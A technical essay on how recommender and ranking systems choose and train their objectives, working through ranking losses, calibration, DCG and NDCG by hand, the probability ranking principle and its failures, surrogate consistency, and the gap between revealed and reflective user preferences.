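# Choosing and Training the Objective of a Recommender: Task-Specific Utility Functions and Good Outcomes

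## How a learned ranker works and what its objective is

A recommender is a system that scores candidate items for a person and shows the highest-scoring ones in order. Shops use recommenders for products, streaming services for films and songs, news sites for articles, and job boards for vacancies. When the items answer a typed query, as in web search, people more often call the system a ranker, but it works in much the same way.

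Most large recommenders learn from data. Engineers choose a number, the objective, and a training procedure adjusts the model until that number stops improving. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out that the metrics a system optimises define its objectives, and that specifying them well is known to be hard. They ask what a social media recommender should optimise for if not engagement (clicks, likes, replies, viewing time).

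A ranker's objective can be either a generic ranking loss or a task-specific utility function. A generic ranking loss rewards placing items labelled relevant, usually the ones people clicked, above the others, whatever the application. A utility function is written for one application and assigns a number to the outcome of showing a particular list. A music service and a public employment office could train their rankers with the same generic loss, but their utility functions would have little in common.

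### One request through the system

When someone opens a news app with millions of articles, scoring them all with a large model would take too long. A faster first step, candidate generation, narrows them to a few hundred. This step can be rough because it only has to select articles. A larger model then scores each remaining article, and the system sorts them by score. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order, for instance to spread out articles by the same author or make room for adverts. The ordered list the user sees is called the slate. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes these three stages as typical of industrial systems.

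On social platforms, the score is mostly a prediction of engagement. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that this is because nobody has a good way to connect a decision about one post to a distant goal such as keeping users happy, whereas engagement gives feedback on every post. The essay estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

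That record becomes the training data for the next model, and it has a flaw. It holds people's responses only to what the previous model showed, in the places where it showed them. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, writes the chance of a click as a product:

P(click) = P(the person looks at that rank) × P(the item is relevant to them)

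If readers always look at the first place and look at the fifth only three times in ten, an article in first place will get over three times as many clicks as an equally relevant one in fifth. A model that treats clicks as a direct measure of interest therefore learns the effects of the old layout along with readers' interests. The log also lacks the counterfactual utility of slates the system didn't show, which is the utility they would have produced if it had shown them.

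### Three classes of loss

A loss is a number that training reduces. Suppose the model scores articles A, B and C at 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The reader sees them in that order and clicks only B.

A pointwise loss treats each article as a separate prediction. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score s into a click probability p, and the loss compares p with the label y, which is 1 for a click and 0 for none:

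L = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

A's score corresponds to a click probability of 0.88, but the user didn't click A, so it adds 2.13 to the loss. The user did click B, which had a probability of 0.82, so it adds 0.20.

A pairwise loss takes one relevant item and one irrelevant item and looks only at the difference between their scores:

L = −log σ(s₊ − s₋)

The loss is 0.97 for the pair B and A, which the model ranks in the wrong order, and 0.31 for the pair B and C, which it ranks correctly. These losses come from the formula of Bayesian Personalised Ranking, a widely used method from 2009. It trains the model so that a randomly chosen relevant item is likely to outscore a randomly chosen irrelevant one (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022, *Fairness in Information Access Systems*).

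A listwise loss takes the whole list at once. One common form turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and compares them with each item's share yᵢ of the total relevance:

L = −Σᵢ yᵢ · log( e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) )

Here the shares are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. All the relevance belongs to B, so the loss is −log 0.33, about 1.10.

If we now add 10 to all three scores, the pairwise and listwise losses stay the same because they depend only on differences between scores. The pointwise loss becomes very large because the model now predicts near-certain clicks on two articles that nobody clicked. So the scores from a purely pairwise or listwise model rank the items, but they need not be meaningful as probabilities.

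### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives each of a large set of articles a 2% chance of a click, about 2 in 100 of them are clicked. Calibration is separate from ranking quality. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, people on most social platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts. A model that predicted the average engagement rate for every post would be well calibrated but useless for ranking them.

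Calibration hardly matters if the system only sorts by one score, but it matters a great deal once the system does arithmetic with its predictions. For example, a system might order posts by P(like) + 3 × P(reply). A post with probabilities of 10% and 1% scores 0.13, so it ranks above a post with 6% and 2%, which scores 0.12. If the reply model doubles every probability, the scores become 0.16 and 0.18 and the order flips, even though the reply model still ranks posts by likelihood of a reply in the same order.

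### DCG and NDCG, worked by hand

The usual yardstick for a ranked list is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. Each item has a gain, which says how relevant it is, and the formula divides that gain by a discount that grows with the item's rank i:

DCG = Σᵢ gainᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

The divisors for the first three ranks are 1, 1.585 and 2. Suppose an editor grades the three articles for this reader on a scale from 0 to 3, and gives A a 1, B a 3 and C a 2. The order A, B, C then scores 1/1 + 3/1.585 + 2/2 = 3.89. The best possible order is B, C, A, which scores 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76. Normalised DCG, or NDCG, divides the first by the second:

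NDCG = DCG / DCG of the ideal order = 3.89 / 4.76 = 0.82

A second version of the formula, common in industry, uses 2^grade − 1 as the gain, so the grades 1, 3 and 2 count as 1, 7 and 3. The same list then gets an NDCG of 0.74. The score changes only because this version uses a different judgment of how much better a 3 is than a 2.

Dividing by the ideal also alters how much each person counts. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric for Top-n*, show this with two cases and a single slot. Think of the cases as two readers. For the first, article 1 is worth 1 and article 2 is worth nothing; for the second, they are worth 1 and 2.5. Always showing article 1 yields an average DCG of 1.00, and always showing article 2 yields 1.25, so article 2 wins. Divide each reader's result by the best that reader could have had,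 and the averages become 0.70 and 0.50, so article 1 wins. (The paper has 0.64 and 0.36, because it divides by the sum of both articles' values. The reversal is the same.)

NDCG is an awkward training target because it changes only when the order of the items changes. Raising B's score from 1.5 to 1.9 leaves the order at A, B, C and NDCG at 0.82, but raising it past 2.0 makes NDCG jump to 0.97. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, measures how a tiny change in the model changes the objective, and a tiny change almost never changes NDCG. Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for NDCG. LambdaMART, a pairwise method, weights each pair by how much NDCG would change if the two items swapped places. ListNet minimises a listwise loss of the kind described above and improves NDCG only indirectly, although *E2E-GRec* says that listwise methods,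 including ListNet, optimise metrics such as NDCG directly.

### A utility over slates

A utility function scores the outcome of showing a slate, and it may depend on who is looking, which items are there and how they stand:

U(person, items, order)

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps a person and a set of candidates to a slate. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected utility,

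V(π) = E[ U(person, items, order) ]

where the average runs over the people who arrive, the candidates available for each of them, and any randomness in the policy's choice or the person's response. Jeunen and colleagues set up the problem in the same way, with "reward" for utility, and note that the reward can depend on the entire slate at once. That is what makes the general problem hard. Three items have 6 possible orders; ten have more than 3.6 million.

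DCG is one such utility. Its gains come from the relevance labels, its position discounts are fixed in advance, and it sums the items' contributions as if no item affected the value of another. Ekstrand and colleagues describe the general form as a sum over ranks of a discount times an item's utility, and show that other familiar metrics differ only in the discount. Precision at k counts the first k places equally and ignores the rest. Rank-biased precision shrinks the discount by a constant factor at each rank. Each discount reflects an assumption about how far down the list people read. A team that trains towards NDCG has therefore adopted a utility function that other people designed for different purposes.

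How good a guess is it? Jeunen and colleagues derive the conditions under which DCG, computed from an old log, gives an unbiased estimate of the reward a new policy would earn:

- What happens in one session does not affect another.
- The chance that a person views an item depends only on its rank.
- The reward from an item does not depend on its neighbours.
- A reward requires both a view and an item of quality.
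- The old policy gave some exposure to everything the new one would show.

Even then, the discounts have to match real viewing habits, and logarithmic discounts are unlikely to. The researchers tested their corrected version for a week on a short-video platform, in an experiment with over 40 million users. On the main feed under the existing policy, its daily values had a correlation of 0.98 with explicit rewards such as likes, while NDCG had a correlation of −0.91. The corrected version's correlation with videos watched to the end was 0.70 and not statistically significant. The researchers suspect the third condition failed there, because people who click on one video leave the feed, which makes each item's reward depend on the others. These correlations cover only a handful of days, though, and both metrics generally moved in the right direction when the researchers compared an improved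 system with its predecessor.

A utility can score a whole list rather than add up scores for individual items. *From Generation to Consumption* (2025) describes re-ranking designs in which a generator proposes several complete lists, an evaluator estimates the value of each list as a whole, and the system shows the list with the highest estimate. Such a utility can account for the fact that a fifth article on the same match is worth less than the first.

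### The four links

Four links connect a purpose to what appears on the screen:

1. The good outcome, stated in words: what the operator wants the recommender to bring about.
2. The utility function, which gives a number to the outcome of showing a slate.
3. The training signal or loss, from which the model learns.
4. The ranking people see.

An error can enter at each step. At the first, the stated outcome may leave out some stakeholders. Stray and colleagues include users, content producers, platforms and non-users in that group.

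The second link usually involves a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome that matters. YouTube optimised for click-through rate until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time after clickbait thumbnails spread across the site, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. YouTube's engineers, quoted in the Institute's comparison of five platforms' feeds, have said that recommendation often involves "solving a surrogate problem and transferring the result to a ...".

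At the third link, an item's position affects how often it is clicked, and a surrogate loss can have a different minimum from the measure it replaces. At the fourth, the candidate generator may have dropped the best item before the model scored it, or someone may override the scores. The comparison of feeds cites leaked TikTok documents on "heating", in which staff push chosen videos into feeds until they reach a set number of views.

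Work on a later link does not repair an earlier one. A more accurate click model would have served YouTube's users more clickbait.

### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

The first two links require some idea of what people want. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from what they do. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. Both ideas come from economics. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces the first to Paul Samuelson in 1938 and notes that both have drawbacks. A reflective preference is what the person would want after thinking about it. Nobody can observe it directly, and behaviour and statements are both imperfect evidence of it.

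*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) describes a closely related idea, "considered" preferences, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. It gives the example of outrage. Many users disapprove of how heated online arguments get but engage with inflammatory posts anyway, and an engagement log records only that they engaged.

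*Recommended Selves* (2026) goes further and argues that behavioural data cannot show second-order preferences at all, meaning preferences about which of one's own inclinations to follow. Someone may click every headline about a faded celebrity and wish they were not the sort of person who does, but their clicks would look the same without that wish.

Some behaviour does hint at what a viewer would prefer, so "cannot" is probably too strong. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that looks for such hints. If a viewer sits through several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension suggests a preference to avoid them, and the viewer decides whether to adopt it. *Compass* separates reflective preferences from stated ones because people often cannot say on demand what they want from a feed, and because their answer changes as they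 use it. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those who got prompts while browsing refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to remember to do it themselves. The sample is tiny, but the wide gap is a reason to doubt that a questionnaire at sign-up would stay accurate for long.

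## When the ranking that minimises a generic loss is not the best one for the task

A ranker that sorts articles by predicted clicks can show the wrong slate even when the labels are perfect, meaning that people click exactly the articles they would be glad to have read, and the model predicts those clicks as well as possible. Sorting by the predictions maximises utility only under certain conditions, which the task may not meet.

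### When sorting is enough

Researchers in information retrieval call the rule of ordering items by their probability of relevance the probability ranking principle. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that certain assumptions justify the rule and that it fails without them. For a slate, these are sufficient:

- Values add up: the slate's utility is a sum with one term per item, the item's value times the attention its position gets.
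- Attention depends only on position, and never rises further down the list.
- An item's value does not depend on the other items in the slate.

Take two items with values v₁ ≥ v₂ and two positions with attention a₁ ≥ a₂. Compare the slate that has the better item first with the slate that has it second:

(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂) − (a₁v₂ + a₂v₁) = (a₁ − a₂)(v₁ − v₂) ≥ 0

Neither factor on the right is negative, so putting the better item first is never worse. This is the two-item case of the rearrangement inequality. In a longer list, swapping any two out-of-order items cannot lower the total, and repeated swaps end in the sorted list. Items left off the slate can be treated as having positions with zero attention, so the same argument shows which items to include.

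*Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking* (Cossock and Zhang) uses this swap to prove that sorting by expected grade maximises expected DCG. *Direct Optimization of Ranking Measures* (Le and Smola, 2008) applies the same inequality to NDCG and precision, so a system that scores items one at a time and then sorts them can do well on those measures too.

Sorting can work even when the utility is not a sum. Suppose the aim is at least one click, and an item with appeal p in a position with attention a gets a click with probability a × p, independently of the others. The chance of no click at all is

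- (1 − a₁p₁)(1 − a₂p₂) with the more appealing item first,
- (1 − a₁p₂)(1 − a₂p₁) with it second.

Both expressions contain 1 and a₁a₂p₁p₂ when multiplied out. Their remaining terms differ by (a₁ − a₂)(p₁ − p₂), the same product as before, so the first expression is never larger than the second. Any other items on the slate multiply both expressions by the same factor. Sorting therefore maximises the chance of at least one click, as long as the clicks are independent.

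### Three articles and two slots

Clicks are often not independent, because people who like one article tend to like similar ones. Suppose a news app has two slots and three articles. A1 satisfies 60% of readers. A2 satisfies 55%, all of whom A1 also satisfies. B1 satisfies the other 40%. The app cannot predict which group a reader belongs to.

| Slate | DCG | Readers who get an article that satisfies them |
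| --- | --- | --- |
| A1, A2 | 0.60 + 0.55/1.585 = 0.947 | 60% |
| A1, B1 | 0.60 + 0.40/1.585 = 0.852 | 100% |

DCG is higher for the slate that gives 40% of readers no good article. A better click model would not help, because the predictions of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40 are already exactly right. The slate scores higher because DCG gives a reader's second good article almost as much credit as the first. That may be correct for a music playlist, in which case A1, A2 is the right slate, but a second good article adds nothing for someone who wants one answer to one question.

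An earlier version of this example comes from W. S. Cooper. Robertson published it, and Li and Zhang (2013) retell it in *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents*. Each of nine documents would satisfy the same 100 users, and only a tenth document would satisfy another 50. Sorting by the probability of satisfying a user puts the tenth document last, so those 50 people go through nine useless ones first. Moving it to second place doesn't affect the other 100, since the first document has already satisfied them.

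NDCG gives a different result for the three articles, but not for a good reason. It divides each reader's score by that reader's ideal score, so an article counts for less with readers who have two suitable ones. The slate A1, A2 then averages 0.60, and the slate A1, B1 averages 0.64. If a fourth article, B2, satisfies the same 40% of readers as B1, the averages become 0.60 for A1, A2 and 0.54 for A1, B1. The order reverses again, although A1 and B1 together still serve every reader.

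Takehi, Diaz and Sakai (2025), in *Diversification as Risk Minimization*, give a similar case with groups of 51% and 49%, each with two suitable documents. NDCG averaged over the groups is 0.51 for a slate that serves only the larger group and 0.502 for a mixed one. (The paper's table has 0.600 for the first slate, which does not follow from its stated probabilities, but the order is the same.) They also prove more generally that when a metric is a sum, as DCG is, computing it for each group and averaging the results weighted by group size gives the ordinary metric, so doing this adds no protection for minorities.

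One remedy is to measure the average loss among the worst-served fraction of users, and to build the slate by adding, at each step, the item that most reduces that loss. The team chooses the fraction: at 100% the measure is the ordinary average, and as the fraction shrinks towards zero only the worst-served group counts, however rare it is. On two search collections and a set of film ratings, this method cut worst-case failures by up to 33%, with a 2% drop in average performance.

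If the aim is to show at least one relevant result, a more direct rule is to fill each position with the item most likely to be relevant, assuming that everything above it is irrelevant (Chen and Karger, *Less is More*, 2006). If A1 is irrelevant, the reader must belong to the 40%, so B1 has probability 1 and A2 has probability 0. When relevance is independent across items, the assumption changes no probabilities and the rule reduces to sorting by probability of relevance. The rule is a shortcut, used because finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the number of candidates grows.

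Chen and Karger tried the rule on 249 search topics from TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations. The share of topics with at least one relevant document in the top ten rose from 0.791 to 0.835, but the average share of relevant documents in the top ten fell from 0.333 to 0.269. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the utility rewards finding at least one relevant document or finding as many as possible.

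### Attention that depends on the items

The proof for sorting also assumed that attention depends only on position. But a misleading or unpleasant item can make people close the app before they see the items below it. Suppose a reader who looks at an item clicks and leaves with probability c, leaves without clicking with probability g, and otherwise moves on to the next item. Item X has c = 0.30 and g = 0.30, and item Y has c = 0.25 and g = 0.05. With X first, the chance of a click is 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.40. With Y first, it is 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.46. Y should go first even though a reader who looks at X is more likely to click.

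If a click on an item is worth u, the same swapping argument shows that it is best to sort by c × u / (c + g). *Click Efficiency* (2011) applies this approach to search results and adverts and finds that the best order generally differs from the order of relevance. If g falls by exactly as much as c rises, c + g is constant and the rule reduces to sorting by c × u.

A task may also call for a particular kind of item in each position. Le and Smola mention a ranking where the first position should go to a government site and the second to a page written by users. Each item then needs a separate score for each position, and the system has to match items to positions with an assignment algorithm, which is slower than sorting but still practical.

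Finding the best order gets much harder when items affect each other's value, as when a £900 laptop looks expensive next to a similar one at £600. Le and Smola note that if the objective includes a term for every pair of items, a system can no longer compute the best order in reasonable time. For search, they suggest allowing at most one result from each source near the top, a cruder constraint that keeps the problem easy to solve.

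### Stakes, scarcity and showing nothing

Some rankings fail because the labels omit how much an item is worth to the reader. A flood warning may matter to only 5% of readers but be worth 100 times as much to them as an ordinary article. Its expected value is 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 0.6 for an article that 60% of readers like. A ranker trained on clicks puts the warning near the bottom. Sorting would work well here if the score were probability times value. Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, noted that the probability of relevance and the degree of relevance lead to different orders, and that neither is adequate alone. They concluded that the only general solution would be to explore the effect of every possible ranking on the user.

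Some errors also do more harm than others, so the page most likely to be relevant isn't always the best one to show. Suppose a health page is right for 90% of the people who search for a symptom, with a value of 1 to each of them, but leads the other 10% to a harmful treatment, with a value of −20. Its expected value is 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1, which is worse than showing no page. A page that is right for 70% and only wastes the others' time, with a value of −1, has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

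When items are scarce, choosing the best slate for each user separately can reduce the total number of good outcomes. Suppose two jobseekers, Ann and Ben, are each shown one vacancy, and each vacancy has one opening. Vacancy X would work out for Ann with probability 0.9 and for Ben with probability 0.8, while vacancy Y would work out with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Sorting by probability shows both of them X, which leads to 0.98 expected hires if the two chances are independent. Showing Ann Y and Ben X leads to 1.5. Because Y is the worse choice for Ann considered alone, the utility has to cover all users together, as it does for a public employment service that must spread applicants over its vacancies.

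Sometimes the best recommendation is none at all. Suppose a phone notification is worth 1 to someone who wants it and costs 0.25 when it interrupts someone who does not. Sending it pays only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 0.25, that is, if p > 0.2

A ranking alone is not enough to make this decision, because some article is always at the top, even if its probability is 0.02. The raw scores from a purely pairwise or listwise model are not enough either. The decision requires a calibrated probability or some other score with a meaningful zero.

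### From the metric to the surrogate

Even a team with good reason to want high NDCG has to train on a surrogate, which may lead to a different ranking.

RankNet, an early neural ranker, minimises a smooth version of the number of pairs in the wrong order. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) shows that a ranking can have fewer wrong pairs but a lower NDCG. If a list has relevant pages at positions 1 and 15 and all other pages are irrelevant, there are thirteen wrong pairs, one for each irrelevant page above the lower relevant one. Moving the relevant pages to positions 4 and 10 reduces the number of wrong pairs to eleven, but NDCG falls from 0.77 to 0.44 because the top of the list no longer has a relevant page.

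LambdaRank, which Burges, Ragno and Le introduced in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, corrects this by specifying the gradient directly, without first writing down a loss. For each pair in which item i is more relevant than item j, training pushes their scores apart with a force of

|ΔNDCG| / (1 + e^(sᵢ − sⱼ))

where ΔNDCG is the change in NDCG if the two items swapped places. In the list above, swapping the relevant page in place 15 with the irrelevant one in place 2 would add 0.23 to NDCG, while swapping it with its neighbour in place 14 would add 0.004. Nearly all the force therefore goes into moves that matter near the top. LambdaMART uses the same forces to train a sequence of decision trees. It is still the basis of the default ranking objective in XGBoost, a popular machine-learning library.

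The evidence that LambdaRank reaches a maximum of NDCG is experimental. Burges describes a test that nudges a trained model's parameters in random directions and checks that average NDCG falls every time. If it falls in all 459 directions tried, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions lead upwards. That supports a local maximum, but a better model may exist further away. Bruch (2021), in *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, points out that LambdaMART's loss is unknown, which makes the method hard to analyse. The method is still easy to adapt to another metric by replacing ΔNDCG with the change in that metric.

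The listwise cross-entropy loss has a proven link to NDCG. The proof is short when a reader clicks one item. The item's rank is 1 plus the number of items with higher scores. Each of those items has e^(its score − the clicked item's score) greater than 1, so the rank is at most the sum of that quantity over the whole list, which equals 1 divided by the clicked item's softmax share. With a single relevant item, NDCG is 1/log₂(1 + rank), and this is never less than 1/rank. Putting the steps together:

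NDCG ≥ 1/rank ≥ share, so −log NDCG ≤ −log share = the loss

If the loss goes to zero, NDCG must go to 1. Bruch extends the bound to graded labels by slightly changing how the loss turns grades into shares.

The bound is much less informative when a model's loss stays well above zero, as it always does in practice. Suppose one model gives the clicked article a share of 0.34 and two other articles 0.33 each. Its loss is 1.08 and its NDCG is 1. Another model gives the clicked article 0.45 and a competing article 0.50. Its loss is lower, at 0.80, but so is its NDCG, at 0.63. Bruch makes the same point with an extreme case, noting that the constant 2 also bounds the NDCG loss, though minimising a constant achieves nothing.

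### When minimising the surrogate maximises the metric

A stronger property is consistency with the metric, which means that whatever minimises the surrogate also maximises the metric, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. In *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011) found that several commonly used surrogates are not consistent with NDCG and showed how to repair them.

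For the three articles from the news app, the repair changes the metric that the ranker maximises from DCG to NDCG. Squared loss pushes each article's score towards its average label, which is 0.60 for A1, 0.55 for A2 and 0.40 for B1. The ranker therefore shows A1, A2, the best slate for DCG. The repaired version, which *Online Learning to Rank with Top-k Feedback* (2016) gives as an example, divides each reader's labels by that reader's ideal DCG before training. The averages become 0.39 for A1, 0.34 for A2 and 0.40 for B1, so the ranker shows B1, A1, the best slate for NDCG. Neither version is designed to maximise the share of readers served.

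*Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) sets out the theoretical guarantees for the softmax loss, another name for the listwise cross-entropy, and its relatives. The softmax loss is consistent with DCG when labels are binary and the loss sums −log share over all the relevant items. But computing the shares means summing over the whole catalogue, which may hold millions of items, so engineers use approximations. Sampled softmax, which compares the relevant item with a random sample of others, is consistent only in the limit as the sample grows. Hierarchical softmax, which arranges the items in a tree, is not consistent. Even a consistent loss can be hard to train. For example, sparsemax, a consistent relative of softmax, gives low-scoring items a probability of exactly zero, and irrelevant items at zero provide no gradient.

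Mean average precision averages precision over the positions of the relevant items. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) proves that no convex surrogate with one score per item can be consistent with this metric. (Convex losses are bowl-shaped, so training can minimise them reliably.) A consistent convex surrogate would need a number of scores that grows with the square of the number of items. For a general loss over pairs, *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) shows that convex surrogates are inconsistent unless P = NP, although consistency is possible for some losses when the data contain complete preferences.

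These results assume unlimited data. Pu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence*, warn that consistency may mean little in practice with a finite sample. Experiments are therefore needed, and some favour a loss that closely matches the metric. Le and Smola trained on a convex bound built from NDCG itself and beat the other methods they tried on a web search dataset by 2–3%. With 100 training queries, their method scored higher than any competitor did with 1,000.

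### The case for generic losses

There are still reasons not to write a utility function and train on it directly. Generic losses have survived for decades partly because they use data very efficiently. A slate of ten articles provides ten labels for a pointwise loss and even more pairs for a pairwise one, but a utility that scores the whole visit provides one number. Ai, Wang and Bendersky (2023) criticise the sorting approach in *Metric-agnostic Ranking Optimization*, but they also acknowledge that satisfaction and engagement vary greatly from person to person, often exist only for a whole list or session, and have to be collected from real users.

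A biased click label may well train a better ranker than an unbiased estimate of the right utility, because the unbiased estimate can have much higher variance. To estimate a new policy's utility from a log, the standard correction divides each observed result by the probability that the old policy would show that slate. A slate that the old policy showed once in a thousand visits gets a weight of 1,000, so a few lucky sessions can dominate training. Gupta warns that rankers trained with such corrections on limited data can be worse than the ones already in production.

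Generic losses also carry over between products. A company can use the same training code, label format and evaluation for films, shoes and search results, and engineers will notice when a number looks wrong. A new utility function needs its own data and checks, and it may contain mistakes that nobody has found yet. If the items are fairly distinct, the stakes similar and the slate short, sorting by relevance may be so close to optimal that a special objective isn't worth the effort.

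A more fundamental argument is that the utility should be kept out of training. On this view, the model learns to predict what will happen, as accurately as possible and with good calibration, and a separate step chooses the slate with the highest expected utility. If the utility changes, only the second step has to change. Chen and Karger did something close to this. They kept the same kind of probabilistic model but changed the selection rule to aim for ten relevant documents out of ten instead of at least one, and the share of topics with a perfect top ten rose from 0.020 to 0.084.

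Cossock and Zhang provide theoretical support for DCG. They bound the loss in DCG by the error in the predicted grades, with an emphasis on the top of the list, so good enough predictions guarantee a nearly optimal order. Small errors can swap only items with nearly equal true values. Suppose two articles have true values of 0.50 and 0.45 and the model predicts 0.47 and 0.48. The model puts them in the wrong order, but this lowers DCG by only 0.05 × (1 − 0.631) = 0.018.

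This argument holds when the predictions contain everything the utility depends on. One probability per item is enough if the items' values add up, but it may not be otherwise. Suppose the probabilities are again 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40, but readers' reactions to the three articles are independent. A1, A2 now satisfies 1 − 0.40 × 0.45 = 82% of readers and A1, B1 satisfies 1 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 76%, so A1, A2 is the better slate. A1, B1 was better when the same readers liked both A1 and A2. The per-article predictions are identical and perfectly calibrated in both cases, so no decision step that uses only those three numbers can choose the better slate both times. It also needs the probability that B1 satisfies a reader who was not satisfied by A1, which a model trained on one label at a time does not provide.

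The predictions must also be accurate for the slates that the decision step will consider, including those the old policy rarely showed. A model can be calibrated on average over the log but badly wrong about unusual slates, and a search for the highest expected utility tends to select slates that the model overrates. These errors matter more when the stakes are high. Overestimating a probability by 0.03 hardly matters for an ordinary article, but for a warning worth 100 it adds 3 to the expected value, which is five times the expected value of the article that 60% of readers like.

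Finally, the model has to be accurate enough that it does not matter much where its remaining errors fall. With limited data or capacity it will be wrong somewhere, and the training loss determines where. Squared error over a whole catalogue penalises predicting 0.04 instead of 0.01 for an item nobody will see as much as it penalises an error of the same size at the top of the list. Including the utility in training has a real benefit in that situation. Predicting first still requires writing a utility later, because the decision step needs one to choose between the lists (A1, A2) and (A1, B1).

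## Stating a good outcome and writing it as a function

Before a team can say whether a news app should show the slate A1, A2 or the slate A1, B1, it has to decide what the app is for. That means deciding whose good counts, what is good for those people, over what period, how to measure it, and who has the authority to settle these questions. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) observe in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* that most earlier work on recommenders with several interested groups either leaves what those groups value implicit or does not address it.

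### Whose good counts

Besides users, the makers of the items and the operator, Burke and colleagues count others who are affected less directly. A songwriter earns royalties when a streaming service recommends someone else's recording of the song. Children get the books that a recommender suggested to their teacher. An agency that enforces equal treatment in hiring has a stake in a job board it never uses. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) also counts the people an item is about, such as a community in a news report. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) points out that driving directions can fill a quiet street with traffic, which harms residents who never opened the app.

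A team can measure how a recommender affects a group without including that group's interests in the objective. For example, a music service can audit how it treats little-known artists without changing its ranking. If it adds the artists' interests to the objective, it has to decide how much listeners' enjoyment or its own revenue may fall to benefit them.

In online shopping, Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022), in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, argue that designers must state on whose behalf the system acts, and they propose acting for both sides at once. The buyer gains the difference between the most they would pay and the price, and the seller gains the price. In the sum, the price cancels:

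(willingness to pay − price) + price = willingness to pay

Suppose a shopper would pay £300 for phone A, which sells for £290, and £280 for phone B, which sells for £180. The buyer gains £10 from A and £100 from B, while the seller takes £290 from A and £180 from B. Adding the buyer's gain to the seller's revenue gives £300 for A and £280 for B, which favours A. But if the seller paid £250 for A and £150 for B, adding the buyer's gain to the seller's profit gives £50 for A and £130 for B, which favours B. Heymann and colleagues treat revenue and profit as equivalent choices for the seller's side, but here the choice changes the recommendation. They tested their method on synthetic shoppers, because real sales data do not contain anyone's true willingness to pay.

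### What people choose

Even a team that cares only about users needs a view of what is good for them. One view is that people's choices are the best guide. Its supporters can argue that people know things about their own lives that no designer knows, that choosing takes time or money, and that nobody else then has to judge what people should want. Behaviour also provides many orders of magnitude more data than surveys do. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which shoppers gained substantially more from personalised rankings than from a bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. But economists usually estimate such gains from people's choices, so the result cannot settle whether choices are a good guide.

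Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) present the main challenge to this view in *The Inversion Problem*. The goal depends on a mental state that the behavioural data do not record, so someone has to infer that state from behaviour, which they call an inversion problem. Their example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry reliably reorders milk, but the owner also has a weakness for Doritos and used to keep only a few small bags in the house. When the pantry detects that the bags empty quickly, it orders bigger ones. It predicts very well what the owner will eat, but this differs from what the owner wants. A conflict of interest cannot explain the failure, because by assumption the pantry's maker earns nothing from selling snacks and wants only a satisfied owner.

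More click data would not show which articles a reader was glad to have read. Suppose two readers each click on 60% of celebrity headlines. The first is glad to have read all of those articles. The second is glad to have read only a third of them, or 20% of all celebrity headlines, and clicked on the rest out of impulse. A perfect click model predicts 0.60 for both readers, however many clicks it is trained on.

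A second behaviour can help if someone knows how it relates to the mental state. Suppose people finish every article they are glad to read and 10% of those they open on impulse. The first reader then finishes the articles behind 60% of the headlines and the second 24%, and algebra recovers the second reader's 20% and 40%. But if people finish 30% of the articles they open on impulse, the second reader's figure is 32%, and the same algebra, still assuming 10%, gives 29% and 31%. Nobody can tell from click and reading logs alone which finishing rate is right. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the task to sonar, where an echo's travel time gives a distance only if you know the speed of sound in water. For behaviour, they say, the missing knowledge is psychology precise enough to give magnitudes, which is rare.

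Kleinberg and colleagues' best real-world evidence is an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. For white users in the United States, the News Feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends, and the reverse held for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content, yet in surveys the same people valued posts from both groups about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions showed no such pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to people scrolling automatically but choosing friends deliberately, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment. But the News Feed and friend suggestions also differ in other ways, and survey respondents may have said they valued both groups equally because that is the respectable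 answer.

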